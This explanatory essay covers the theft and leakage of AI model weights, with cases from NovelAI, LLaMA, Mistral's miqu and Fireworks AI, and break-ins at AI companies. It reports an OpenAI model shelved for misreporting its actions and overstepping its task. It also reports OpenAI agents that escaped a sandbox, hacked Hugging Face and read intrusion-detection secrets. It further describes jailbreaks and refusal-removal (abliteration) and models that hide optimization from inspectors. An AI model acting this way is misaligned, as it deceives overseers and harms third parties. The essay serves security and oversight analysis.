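# Theft and leakage of the weights of AI models kept only for study

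## What model weights are and why a developer might train a model only to study it

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the model predicts its training data well, and the finished weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their most capable models on servers they control and sell access to the output. Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models for anyone to download, which makes them open-weight models.

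A developer can train a model, keep the weights from customers, and have its own researchers examine the model to find out what it learned and how it works. A study-only model lets the developer learn from a powerful system without giving outsiders access to it, but only while the developer has the sole copy. The weights can leak if someone with permitted access passes them on or a mistake exposes them, and outsiders can steal them. In either case, people the developer didn't choose can then use the model as they like.

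### Running a model, and what a thief needs

A common format stores each weight in two bytes. In that format, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive.

Running the model takes more equipment than storing it. An operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, which turn the user's text into numbers and pass them through the model layer by layer, until the last layer gives a probability for each possible next word fragment. The numbers produced between the first step and the last are called activations. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model from its internal workings, relies mainly on these activations. Researchers therefore cannot leave the weights locked in storage, because they have to load and run the model with tools attached that read its activations.

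An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a thief would need 25 of them to hold those 2 terabytes, and a few more for the activations. Storing each weight in half a byte would cut the number to seven but make the model's output somewhat worse. A company or a government can easily buy or rent that much hardware, but most hobbyists would struggle to.

Sella Nevo, who directs a centre at the research institute RAND, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a thief also needs some skill in machine learning and perhaps the model's exact architecture, the plan of its layers, which the file does not always reveal. He called all this "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. By the estimates he cited, training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, before counting talent and infrastructure.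 Running a large language model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Those figures are from 2024, and a thief with one small cluster would pay more per token than a company serving millions of people, but the gap is so wide that nearly all the expense still lies in making the file.

Training runs for weeks or months, and developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. The most valuable of the earlier checkpoints is the base model, saved at the end of the long first phase, when the model has learned to predict text and little else. Further training turns the base model into a product that follows instructions, refuses some requests and carries out long tasks. One base model can serve for several products, so a developer that guards or deletes only the finished version of a withheld model leaves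 behind a base model that holds most of the value and can still be stolen.

### Microscope AI

The fullest case for training a capable model and never letting it act comes from Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019. It is recorded second-hand in Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which Hubinger wrote after long exchanges with Olah, warning that the interpretation was his own. According to Hubinger, Olah thought that people worried about AI had conceded too quickly that somebody must build agents, systems that take actions in the world. Olah proposed using machine learning as a microscope instead. Developers would train a model to predict a large body of data, use interpretability tools to see what it had learned, and leave the acting to people. His example was Google Translate, which ordinarily gives users only translations. Treating it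 as a microscope would give them access to all the knowledge of language that it must contain in order to translate.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, reduced the idea to two steps:

1. Train a predictive model on the data you want to understand, and use interpretability tools throughout to check that it performs no optimization, meaning no internal search for whatever best achieves some goal.
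2. Use the same tools to learn what the model found in the data, and let that guide human decisions.

The check in the first step matters because a model with its own goals might deceive the people inspecting it. If the tools show any optimization, the developers stop.

Hubinger acknowledged that it is unclear whether anyone can separate prediction from optimization, since a model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent in this situation?" is probably running some kind of search. Even if the two can be separated, a model might start optimizing and hide it before the tools detect the change. He also saw limits to a microscope's usefulness. It suits a small number of important decisions, such as those of a chief executive or a research director, where keeping a person in charge is inexpensive. It would not help with fine motor control, or with masses of small decisions for which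 a human is too expensive. According to Hubinger, Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents and put more hope in auditing models before deployment.

The 2019 post does not cover who should hold the weights, how to guard them, or what to do with them when the study is over. Hubinger does not discuss this in his description of microscope AI in the 2020 overview either. The nearest he comes is a remark in the post about auditing, that developers who find something dangerous in a model can throw it out and try again. He means that they should abandon the model and train another, and he does not discuss whether anyone erases the file. The gap is understandable for its time, since Hubinger's example of a successful predictor in 2020 was GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had already published.

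Theft is still a gap in the safety argument. A microscope is safe partly because its weights contain no search for ways to reach a goal, if the inspection worked, and partly because its owner never connects it to anything. A thief need not keep it disconnected, and can train the stolen weights further until the model works as an agent. Hubinger thought microscopes might last only if the largest AI coalition had a strong lead over the next largest, in which case it could stick with them for quite some time. Theft would shrink that lead at once if the runner-up got a copy of the leader's model.

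### How a model comes to be held back

Hubinger gives no example of a large model trained as a microscope, but small models made for study are common. In what Olah's team called the auditing game, one researcher secretly altered an image classifier, for example so that it labelled pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and a colleague had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools. Nobody would go to much trouble to steal that network, but theft becomes a serious worry when the model researchers want to examine is also among the most capable in existence.

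Some developers have withheld a model from the public but shared it with researchers. They can let researchers use the model on the company's servers, or they can send out the weights, as Meta did in 2023 with LLaMA, which soon leaked. Every recipient of the weights holds a full copy, so the developer depends on each recipient's security.

A developer may also build a model to sell and then decide not to release it. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. It confirmed the decision on 28 September, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* describes the model as better than GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, at writing and at handling complex jobs on its own. In internal tests, though, it sometimes gave users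 a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond its assigned task without checking back, and used outside tools and services when that could be risky. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the trade-off between keeping a model within its authorisation and having it keep working when a task gets hard.

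According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later generations of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the faults, and apply further training that rewards the right behaviour. Digital Trends reported only that OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model. On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not identify its base model.

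OpenAI trained the shelved model to act, so it differs from a model built as a research instrument. Its base model still has commercial value, which gives the company an ordinary business reason to guard it. The finished version is closer to a study-only model, since investigating what went wrong presumably requires keeping the faulty checkpoint and running it. The faults that stopped the release would not deter many thieves, who would get a model that did some things better than the one on sale and could try to train the faults out themselves.

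### Why a stolen copy undoes the decision not to release

A company that sells access to a model can cut off that access within hours, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and the thief can make more copies. If the police later seize a drive with the weights on it, nobody can show that it held the only stolen copy.

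When someone runs a stolen copy of a model on private hardware, the developer also can't see what they do with it and has no account to ban. Anthropic recently disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had found to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes that discovery partly to Claude running on a closed system that Anthropic oversees.

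Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a person who holds the weights can train the refusals away. Nevo regarded this as settled when he spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, and there have since been many examples among open-weight models. A technique called abliteration removes a model's tendency to refuse. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version, and a search for the word on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 results. Garraghan's firm sells protection for AI systems and has an interest in alarming people, but anyone can check the Hugging Face listing.

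Mindgard's own demonstration on Kimi 2.6 bears less directly on theft. Over about a week, its researchers got around the model's restrictions by persuading it that it was running in a secure test environment, and then obtained instructions for bombs and nerve agents. They changed the model's operating instructions but not its weights, and similar tricks work on closed models. With open weights, however, this can happen without the developer knowing.

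A model kept only for study might never have been trained to refuse requests. Developers add refusals in the later stages of training to make a product fit for customers, and a model trained only to predict text and kept so that researchers can study its internals has no customers. Users of Kimi have to remove its refusals, but someone who stole a study-only model could skip that step.

People who think open weights do more good than harm still have reason to object to a theft, even if it might look to them like an unplanned release. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter arguing that open models help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the leading closed ones had misclassified the work as an attack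 and refused to help. But this argument for open weights depends on everybody having the model, and a thief who keeps the weights private gets the capability while defenders get nothing.

Rodriguez suggested to Nevo that the next generation of models would soon overtake a stolen one. Nevo agreed that this matters in competition between countries, though he thought a theft could still give the attacker years of advantage. He thought it mattered much less for deliberate misuse, his main worry, because a model that can help someone do something terrible is still dangerous when a better one comes out a few months later. That seems right, but the stolen copy adds little once the attacker can get an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability. Moonshot concedes that Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall, but claims that it beats some of them at particular tasks, such as rebuilding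 software projects from scratch. For common skills like programming, then, keeping weights secret may help only for a short time. It helps more when the withheld model can do something that no public model can, and a developer is most likely to hold back that kind of model.

### Stolen access, distillation and stolen code

News reports of "stolen AI" often describe stolen access to a model rather than stolen weights. An intruder with a stolen password or access key can use the model, sometimes heavily, but it still runs on the developer's machines, so the developer can read the logs and cancel the key. If the stolen account belongs to someone with permission to read the weights, which some interpretability researchers need, the intruder can also copy the weights file.

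Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model gains part of the old one's ability without anyone needing the old one's weights. It takes a large number of outputs, so a developer can largely prevent it by not releasing the model, unless it trains its own products on the withheld model's outputs. Those products then have some of the model's ability, and outsiders can distil it from them.

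Stolen code, meaning the programs and methods a company uses for training, saves a competitor research time. The competitor still has to find the data and pay for the computing, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars according to Nevo's figures. Code is worth more to someone who already has the weights, because it can supply architectural details that the weights file leaves out.

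## Weights that have leaked or been stolen, 2022 to 2026

Three companies have certainly lost control of model weights since 2022, and a fourth has probably lost some belonging to its customers. An intruder took image models from NovelAI. Someone put Meta's LLaMA on a file-sharing network a week after Meta offered it to researchers. A customer's employee posted a model made by the French company Mistral. Most recently, criminals reached customers' models at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses. None of these developers was keeping its model only for study, and none of the models was the most capable of its day. The cases are therefore good evidence of how weights get out but much poorer evidence of who would try to steal a withheld frontier model.

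### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and generating pictures, run by Anlatan. According to a copy of its Wikipedia article at iiab.live, the image generator launched on 3 October 2022. It was a custom version of Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights anyone could download, and Anlatan had trained it further on anime pictures. Customers could generate pictures from typed descriptions, but nobody outside the company had permission to hold the weights.

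Three days after the launch, an intruder got into Anlatan's private repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub and copied the models and the software around them. The files soon appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan as a torrent, which has no central host because everyone who downloads the file also passes pieces of it to others. Strangers were already running Anlatan's product by the time the company acknowledged the breach, within a day or so.

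Stable Diffusion ran on ordinary gaming hardware, and so did Anlatan's version. One repository that pointed to the leak had a name ending in "4chan-lowvram-ver", which suggests an edition for graphics cards with little memory. Hobbyists also blended the leaked weights with those of other image models by averaging them. Many users believe that Anything V3, a popular anime model released that autumn, contains some of the leaked weights.

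Anlatan could still send copyright complaints. GitHub (2022) published one from 30 November, in which the company asked it to remove that repository and 23 copies that other users had made. Anlatan wrote that it had caught the same user distributing its "model and development code" once before. Eight weeks after the break-in, it was still trying to get links to the files removed from a site that cooperates with such requests. It had no comparable way to remove the torrent or the copies on people's own computers.

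### LLaMA, early 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a family of four base models with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta reported that the 13-billion-weight version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most of Meta's tests, which made the files attractive to people who couldn't afford a data centre.

Meta licensed the weights for non-commercial research. Academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories could apply through a form, and Meta decided case by case. Approved applicants downloaded the weights to their own machines.

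On 3 March a 4chan user posted a torrent of all four models, which total about 235 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The leak was public, so Meta did not need a detection system to learn of it. Someone proposed adding the torrent link to the download instructions on Meta's GitHub page to save the company bandwidth. Meta has not publicly named the person who passed the files on.

A week after the torrent appeared, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that compressed the weights to four bits each and ran the smallest model on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford then trained the same model to follow instructions, for less than $600, and called the result Alpaca. They had Meta's permission to hold the weights, but after they published their data and method, anyone with the torrent could repeat the work. Another academic team released its improved model, Vicuna, as a file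 of differences to add to the original weights. This respected Meta's licence because the file was useless alone, but it worked equally well with a leaked copy.

Meta sent takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face, which removed some links and copies. The legal basis for the notices was uncertain because courts hadn't settled whether copyright covers weights, since a training process produces them rather than a human author. In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks beforehand. In July Meta published the weights of the next generation, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use, which made the leak mostly moot for the company. A developer that had withheld a model because it was dangerous could not resolve a leak this way.

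LLaMA is the closest precedent for a developer that sends the weights of a withheld model to outside researchers for study. The vetting may have been sensible for each applicant and still have failed, because one bad recipient was enough. If each recipient independently has a probability *p* of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients leaks them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were one per cent, an invented figure, the chance of a leak would be about 10 per cent with ten recipients, 63 per cent with a hundred and more than 99 per cent with five hundred.

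The comparison with LLaMA is imperfect, mostly in ways that favour a careful developer. Meta wanted LLaMA to circulate widely among researchers, and later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access. A laboratory sharing a dangerous model could instead choose five groups it knew well and inspect their computers first. But LLaMA attracted hobbyists who mostly wanted to play with it, whereas a more capable model would give outsiders much better reason to bribe a recipient or break into a recipient's machines, which is not hard to do at a university department.

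### Mistral's "miqu", January 2024

In late January 2024 an account called Miqu Dev uploaded a model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face without saying where it came from. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said on X on 31 January that it was an old Mistral model. Mistral had hurriedly built it by further training Llama 2, to have something to offer its first few early-access customers. Those customers were allowed to hold a copy, and Mensch blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of them for the leak.

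Users had guessed within days that the model came from Mistral, partly because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's other models. It is harder to tell how long the customer had held the weights before the upload. Mensch wrote that the main training had finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, 27 September 2023. A customer could therefore have held the weights for up to four months, and nothing Mistral has made public rules out earlier copies that nobody posted.

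The uploaded files contained a compressed version of the model. The largest file was under 50 gigabytes, so enthusiasts could run the model on two good graphics cards. They also wanted to train it further, which was awkward in the compressed format, so they converted the weights back to two bytes each. The conversion could not restore the precision lost in compression, but it worked well enough for people to build a series of derivatives and merge the model with others.

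Mistral barely tried to get the model back. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader consider attribution, and the files stayed up. Mistral had little reason to do more, because it had better models by then and the leak was decent advertising. Mensch also said the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that can help a developer identify which customer's copy got out and may deter other customers from being careless.

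### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Fireworks AI rents out the computing and software that businesses need to run and adapt AI models, and has more than 10,000 customers. The models at risk in October 2026 belonged to these customers. Most were probably open-weight models that customers had trained further on their own data, since open models are Fireworks' main business. Each customer could hold its own model, and Fireworks also had to store the weights to run it.

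Fireworks discovered the first of two breaches on 6 October. Someone had used internal Fireworks credentials to get into a number of customer accounts. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks traced this breach to a well-known criminal group motivated by money. On 23 October, intruders attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and ran their own program on them, exposing more customer data. Fireworks hasn't said who was behind the second breach, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

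Fireworks' account of the first breach changed during the investigation. Its original bulletin said that someone had accessed environment variables, the settings in which software keeps passwords and access keys, but that there was no evidence anyone had reached customers' models. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes the revised bulletin of 9 November, which said Fireworks had also found "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Fireworks had noticed the second intrusion on the day it happened. It knew about the first intruder on 6 October but took nearly five more weeks, with the help of hired experts, to report that models were involved.

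"Incomplete models" could mean checkpoints from unfinished training jobs, which a thief could run, or fragments of files, which might be useless. "Impact" is even vaguer and could mean anything from opening a folder to copying it. The Russian business outlet Инк lists model weights among the compromised data, but it treats the two breaches as one incident, so its list doesn't show which intrusion exposed them. At most, these statements support the conclusion that criminals reached some customers' weights in the first breach, probably copied them, and may have got more in the second.

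The known uses of the stolen material involve keys and personal data. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of shared data. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) reports that an attacker used that key to copy records of programming sessions, found further passwords in them, and put a doctored extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Uber lost the driving-licence details of thousands of drivers.

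Criminals like these have reason to prefer keys to weights, because a stolen key gives them a model that is already running on hardware somebody else pays for. To earn anything from a stolen model, they would have to find a buyer or rent chips. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz followed two keys stolen in the same wave of attacks. The thieves tested each key within 30 minutes and later made about 2.5 million calls with the two, which cost more than $100,000 at list prices. A group that makes its money from keys might copy weights because they happened to be in the same place, and then do nothing with them.

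Fireworks revoked credentials, tightened its systems and told the police and its customers. Notion, which makes workplace software, disconnected from Fireworks and deleted the data it kept there. Cursor cancelled its key and moved its traffic elsewhere, but none of these steps affects any weights already taken.

### Hosting companies as a way in

In 2023 the firm Lasso Security showed that a company which stores other people's models is a promising target. It searched Hugging Face for access tokens that users had left in public files and found at least 1,500 that worked, for more than 700 business accounts. TechRadar's *Millions of Meta LLama AI platform users could be at risk* reports that over 10,000 private models could be accessed with these tokens. Because the tokens were genuine, Hugging Face's systems would have treated a thief as a legitimate user.

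In tests presented in August 2024, researchers at Wiz uploaded malicious models to hosting services and then broke out of the containers, the software compartments that are supposed to separate customers on a shared machine. According to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), this worked at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, and one of the researchers, Hillai Ben-Sasson, spoke of "millions of confidential AI artifacts", including models, datasets and code. Wiz sells cloud security, so it benefits when people worry about the cloud, but all three hosts fixed the faults, which is reasonable confirmation that they were real.

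These were tests, not thefts, but they show that Fireworks was not uniquely careless. Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported security incidents between the start of October and early November 2026. It found no single flaw behind the incidents and too little evidence to blame one group.

### Which routes the weights took

In three of the four cases, the weights got out through permitted holders or suppliers. LLaMA and miqu leaked through people the developer had chosen to trust, and Fireworks' customers lost control of their models through a supplier. NovelAI is the only case in which an outsider took weights by getting past the defences of the company that had made the model, and even there the weights were in repositories on GitHub, so some of those defences belonged to another firm. The count depends a little on whether Fireworks is treated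 as a supplier or as the company that was breached, since the first breach there was a failure of Fireworks' own credentials.

Several leading developers have for years run their models on machines rented from cloud companies, and nobody publishes a count of the copies that were never leaked or stolen. The four cases therefore can't show how often weights are leaked or stolen, but they do suggest that a developer's own security is only part of the protection.

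A study-only model has no customers, so its weights cannot leak through a customer's employee, the way those of Mistral's miqu did. If only the developer's own staff examine the model, the weights also cannot leak through outside recipients, the way LLaMA's did, although a staff member could still leak them. Suppliers remain a risk whenever the developer rents its computers or gives contractors access to them. In 2026 outsiders used a vendor to reach Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview, though they could only use the model and did not obtain its weights.

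The second Fireworks breach matters more here than the first, though the evidence about models is weaker, because the intruders reached research and development machines, the kind that would hold a model kept for interpretability work. Fireworks reported no further sign of them on its customer platform. Companies often guard development machines less strictly than public-facing systems because researchers need to install tools, move files and try things.

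### Has anyone confirmed a theft?

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review written for governments by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Three of the four cases fit that finding easily. The LLaMA and miqu weights were leaked rather than stolen, because the people who first shared them had received them with permission. The Fireworks breaches came ten months after that date.

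The NovelAI theft is an exception to the finding if the finding covers every kind of model. An outsider took the weights without permission and put them on the internet. The theft is very well confirmed, because anybody could check that the weights worked, and NovelAI announced the break-in and declared under penalty of perjury that the information in its complaint to GitHub was accurate.

The report most likely omits the case because it covers general-purpose AI and the dangers of the most advanced systems, while NovelAI's model was an anime picture generator that a small company built on top of a free model. Anlatan's first announcement may also have helped keep the case off lists of stolen weights, since it described the loss as software and source code. It would be more accurate to say that, as of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed theft of the weights of a leading general-purpose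 model, but at least one confirmed theft of a lesser model's weights. It is a mistake to quote the broader statement as a sign that nobody steals weights, or to cite NovelAI as proof that OpenAI's or Google's weights are easy to steal. Anlatan had released its image model only three days before the theft, faced very different attackers and had far less money for security.

### Thefts the public would not hear about

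The NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu leaks came to light quickly because in each case the person who had the files published them. The short delays are therefore almost no evidence of how well the companies could detect a copy. Meta and Mistral might never have known if those people had kept the files private.

Criminals who work for money also tend to be discovered eventually, because their victims get ransom notes or enormous bills. A government that stole a rival's model would have strong reasons to stay silent, since disclosure would prompt the victim to close the hole and might bring sanctions. The victim might also not detect the theft. F5, an American company whose equipment directs traffic for large websites, learned in August 2025 that intruders had stolen some of its source code and details of unfixed flaws. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) reports that investigators believe the intruders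 had been inside for at least 12 months. The malicious software they reportedly used is associated with a Chinese espionage group. F5 is an imperfect parallel, because source code is much smaller than a set of frontier weights and easier to smuggle out, but the case shows that a competent technology company can fail for a year to notice thieves in its network.

The lack of publicly known thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. Suppose that a silent theft has a one in ten chance of becoming public within a few years. This figure is invented, and the true one could be lower. If there had been three such thefts, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if there had been no thefts. Someone who already thought three thefts likely should therefore hardly change their mind after hearing of none.

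Investigators have also become harder to hire. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October 2026, and most had seen breaches rise sharply, often by 30 to 100 per cent. In The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), the head of the Israeli firm Sygnia says it turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. Fireworks would not have learned that models were affected if experts hadn't kept looking for a month. A victim that can't hire investigators may fix the vulnerability and change its passwords without ever finding out what was stolen.

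The Fireworks case also became public partly because of what else was stolen. Uber had to notify its drivers and the attorneys general of several states, because American state laws require companies to disclose the loss of personal data such as licence numbers. Notion and Cursor also had customers to warn. A study-only model has no customers, and its weights aren't personal records like licence numbers. If someone copied them, the developer might be the only one able to notice, and it would have a reason to keep quiet because disclosing the theft would be embarrassing.

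## Break-ins at AI companies in which no weights are known to have been taken

In 2023 OpenAI kept a break-in from the public, though nobody claims that the intruder got any weights. By then a Google engineer was taking thousands of pages of engineering files from his employer. In 2026 outsiders used a restricted Anthropic model, testers got into Anthropic's staff chat, and OpenAI's own AI agents took over part of its research systems. Most of these intrusions never got near the weights, so they can't show how well the companies guard them. Only the agents came close enough to raise a serious question about the weights, and OpenAI's published account doesn't answer it.

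### OpenAI's staff forum, 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, relies on two people familiar with the incident, who said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models.

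Design details from such a forum could help someone who already had the weights, but nobody can assemble a working model from messages. Staff chat is more useful to a thief still looking for a way into the company's systems, because people paste passwords into it. The attacker who copied Cursor's programming sessions in the Fireworks case found passwords in them. There is no public evidence that the hacker found any at OpenAI.

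OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the FBI or any other police force because they thought national security was not at stake. As far as they knew, the hacker was acting privately, not for another country. The public heard about the breach 15 months later. The claim that the hacker got no further than the forum comes from two anonymous people, and no police investigation tested it.

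The executives did not tell the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. By that standard, a company could also stay silent about the theft of a study-only model, whose weights belong to no customer or partner. OpenAI might treat stolen weights as far more serious than stolen chat messages, but its 2023 decision is a real example of the silence that was only hypothetical in the previous section.

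Some employees took the breach as a warning about foreign governments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical programmes at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop China and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He called the dismissal politically motivated, while the company said his security concerns had not led to it. His memo gives an insider's opinion of the company's defences but does not show that anyone had got through them.

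### Linwei Ding and Google's engineering files

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and had access to confidential information about its AI supercomputers. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on Google's own cloud service, and he continued for about a year. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

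NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors said Ding took files on Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom networking card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine for training large models. The article doesn't list any weights among them, so the files could help a competitor build training machines but wouldn't give it a model.

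In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presents the crime as a theft for China's benefit. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while uploading the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, though news reports often describe the case as Chinese espionage. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, about twice the top of the recommended range.

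In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that he is appealing his conviction. The courts have so far established that an employee stole from Google while setting up his own company in China, but not that he did so for a state.

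Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued that a wide range of Google's employees and contractors could open many of the documents. The jury still convicted him. A company has to let many engineers read about the machines they work on, but it can limit access to an unreleased model's weights to a few people. Nothing in the case shows that Ding had permission to read any model's weights.

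The amount of data was also small, about 14,000 pages according to Infobae. Even at a generous one megabyte per page, that is 14 gigabytes, less than one per cent of the size of the 2-terabyte model described earlier. Ding's year of uploads shows that a trusted employee can take documents out a few at a time, but it is much weaker evidence that he could have taken a frontier model's weights the same way.

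### A vendor and a test at Anthropic, 2026

In April 2026, news organisations reported that outsiders had used a vendor's environment to access Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. They had access to the model but not to its weights, and came no closer to obtaining a copy.

A developer could run into the same problem with a study-only model if it hired contractors to test it. How bad this would be depends on what the contractors need. A contractor who checks whether the model gives dangerous answers only needs to exchange text with it, so a stolen contractor account would expose no more than that. Interpretability researchers need the model's activations, which an ordinary interface doesn't supply, so the developer has to build them a special tool, let them work on its own machines or send them the weights. Only sending the weights gives them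 a copy that they can lose.

In October 2026 testers got into Anthropic's Slack, the chat service on which its staff do much of their work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who mentions the test briefly in his newsletter, thezvi, calls them red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. He writes that they got in through flaws in third-party products, and he considers it the scariest of the recent hacks. His second-hand commentary doesn't establish which conversations the testers could read or whether they could have reached other systems.

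The test still suggests that staff chat remained vulnerable three and a half years after the breach at OpenAI, even at a company that takes security seriously. This matters for a study-only model because the people studying it presumably use the same chat service as everyone else to discuss it, including where they keep the checkpoints and how to load them. An intruder who read those messages would learn where to look, but would still have to get into the storage.

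### OpenAI's agents, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents that could use a computer, and it turned off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Another was a research prototype of similar size that OpenAI never intended to release.

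OpenAI's technical report says that only a small number of staff used the prototype, and only for internal research. This makes it one of the closest publicly known models to a study-only frontier model. It differs in that OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, whereas a model built purely as an instrument for study would not act at all.

The test environment was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out by exploiting flaws in shared software that supplied them with programs, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages, of which about 700 took part in the attack. Most of the agents came from the prototype. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation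 that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

The agents took credentials, source code and private test data from Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't list weights among what they took, although Hugging Face also stores private models for its customers.

The agents came closest to OpenAI's own weights on 19 July. Some of them came from another unreleased model, and they reused keys that earlier agents had left behind. They gained full administrator control of a research cluster (a group of linked computers) and read 956 stored secrets, the passwords and keys that programs use to get into other systems. Some of these secrets belonged to the tool OpenAI used to detect intruders.

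That tool did raise an alarm. According to the timeline in OpenAI's report, the first alert came at 12:03 UTC, the agents read the secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. A human thief with the same access would have had the same amount of time to act.

### Whether the weights were within reach

OpenAI says in its technical report that the incident did not affect customer data or the functioning and availability of its products, but none of these categories covers the weights of an unreleased model. It describes the cluster the agents controlled and names some of the 956 secrets they read, but does not say whether any of the 956 would have given access to the storage that held weights.

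Administrator control of that cluster didn't necessarily give the agents access to weights. When OpenAI tests a model, the model runs on one set of machines and sends commands to separate virtual machines, called sandboxes, which carry them out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the captured cluster as one that supported these sandboxes, so the weights could have been elsewhere. The stolen secrets are harder to dismiss as a possible route to the weights, because a key read on one system can give access to another, and the agents tried several of the cloud permissions they had obtained.

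By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down everything running on the prototype's family of models and locked down the weights. It found one more little-used checkpoint from the family and shut that down on 29 July. It also moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from research locations, and began replacing the keys that protected them.

OpenAI seems to have stored the weights in more places, and with looser access, than it was comfortable with once it understood what had happened. The late discovery also suggests that the company didn't have a complete list of its checkpoints ready, even for a model that few people used. But a careful company would have taken the same steps whether or not the weights had been exposed, and OpenAI surely took them partly to keep anyone from running the prototype again.

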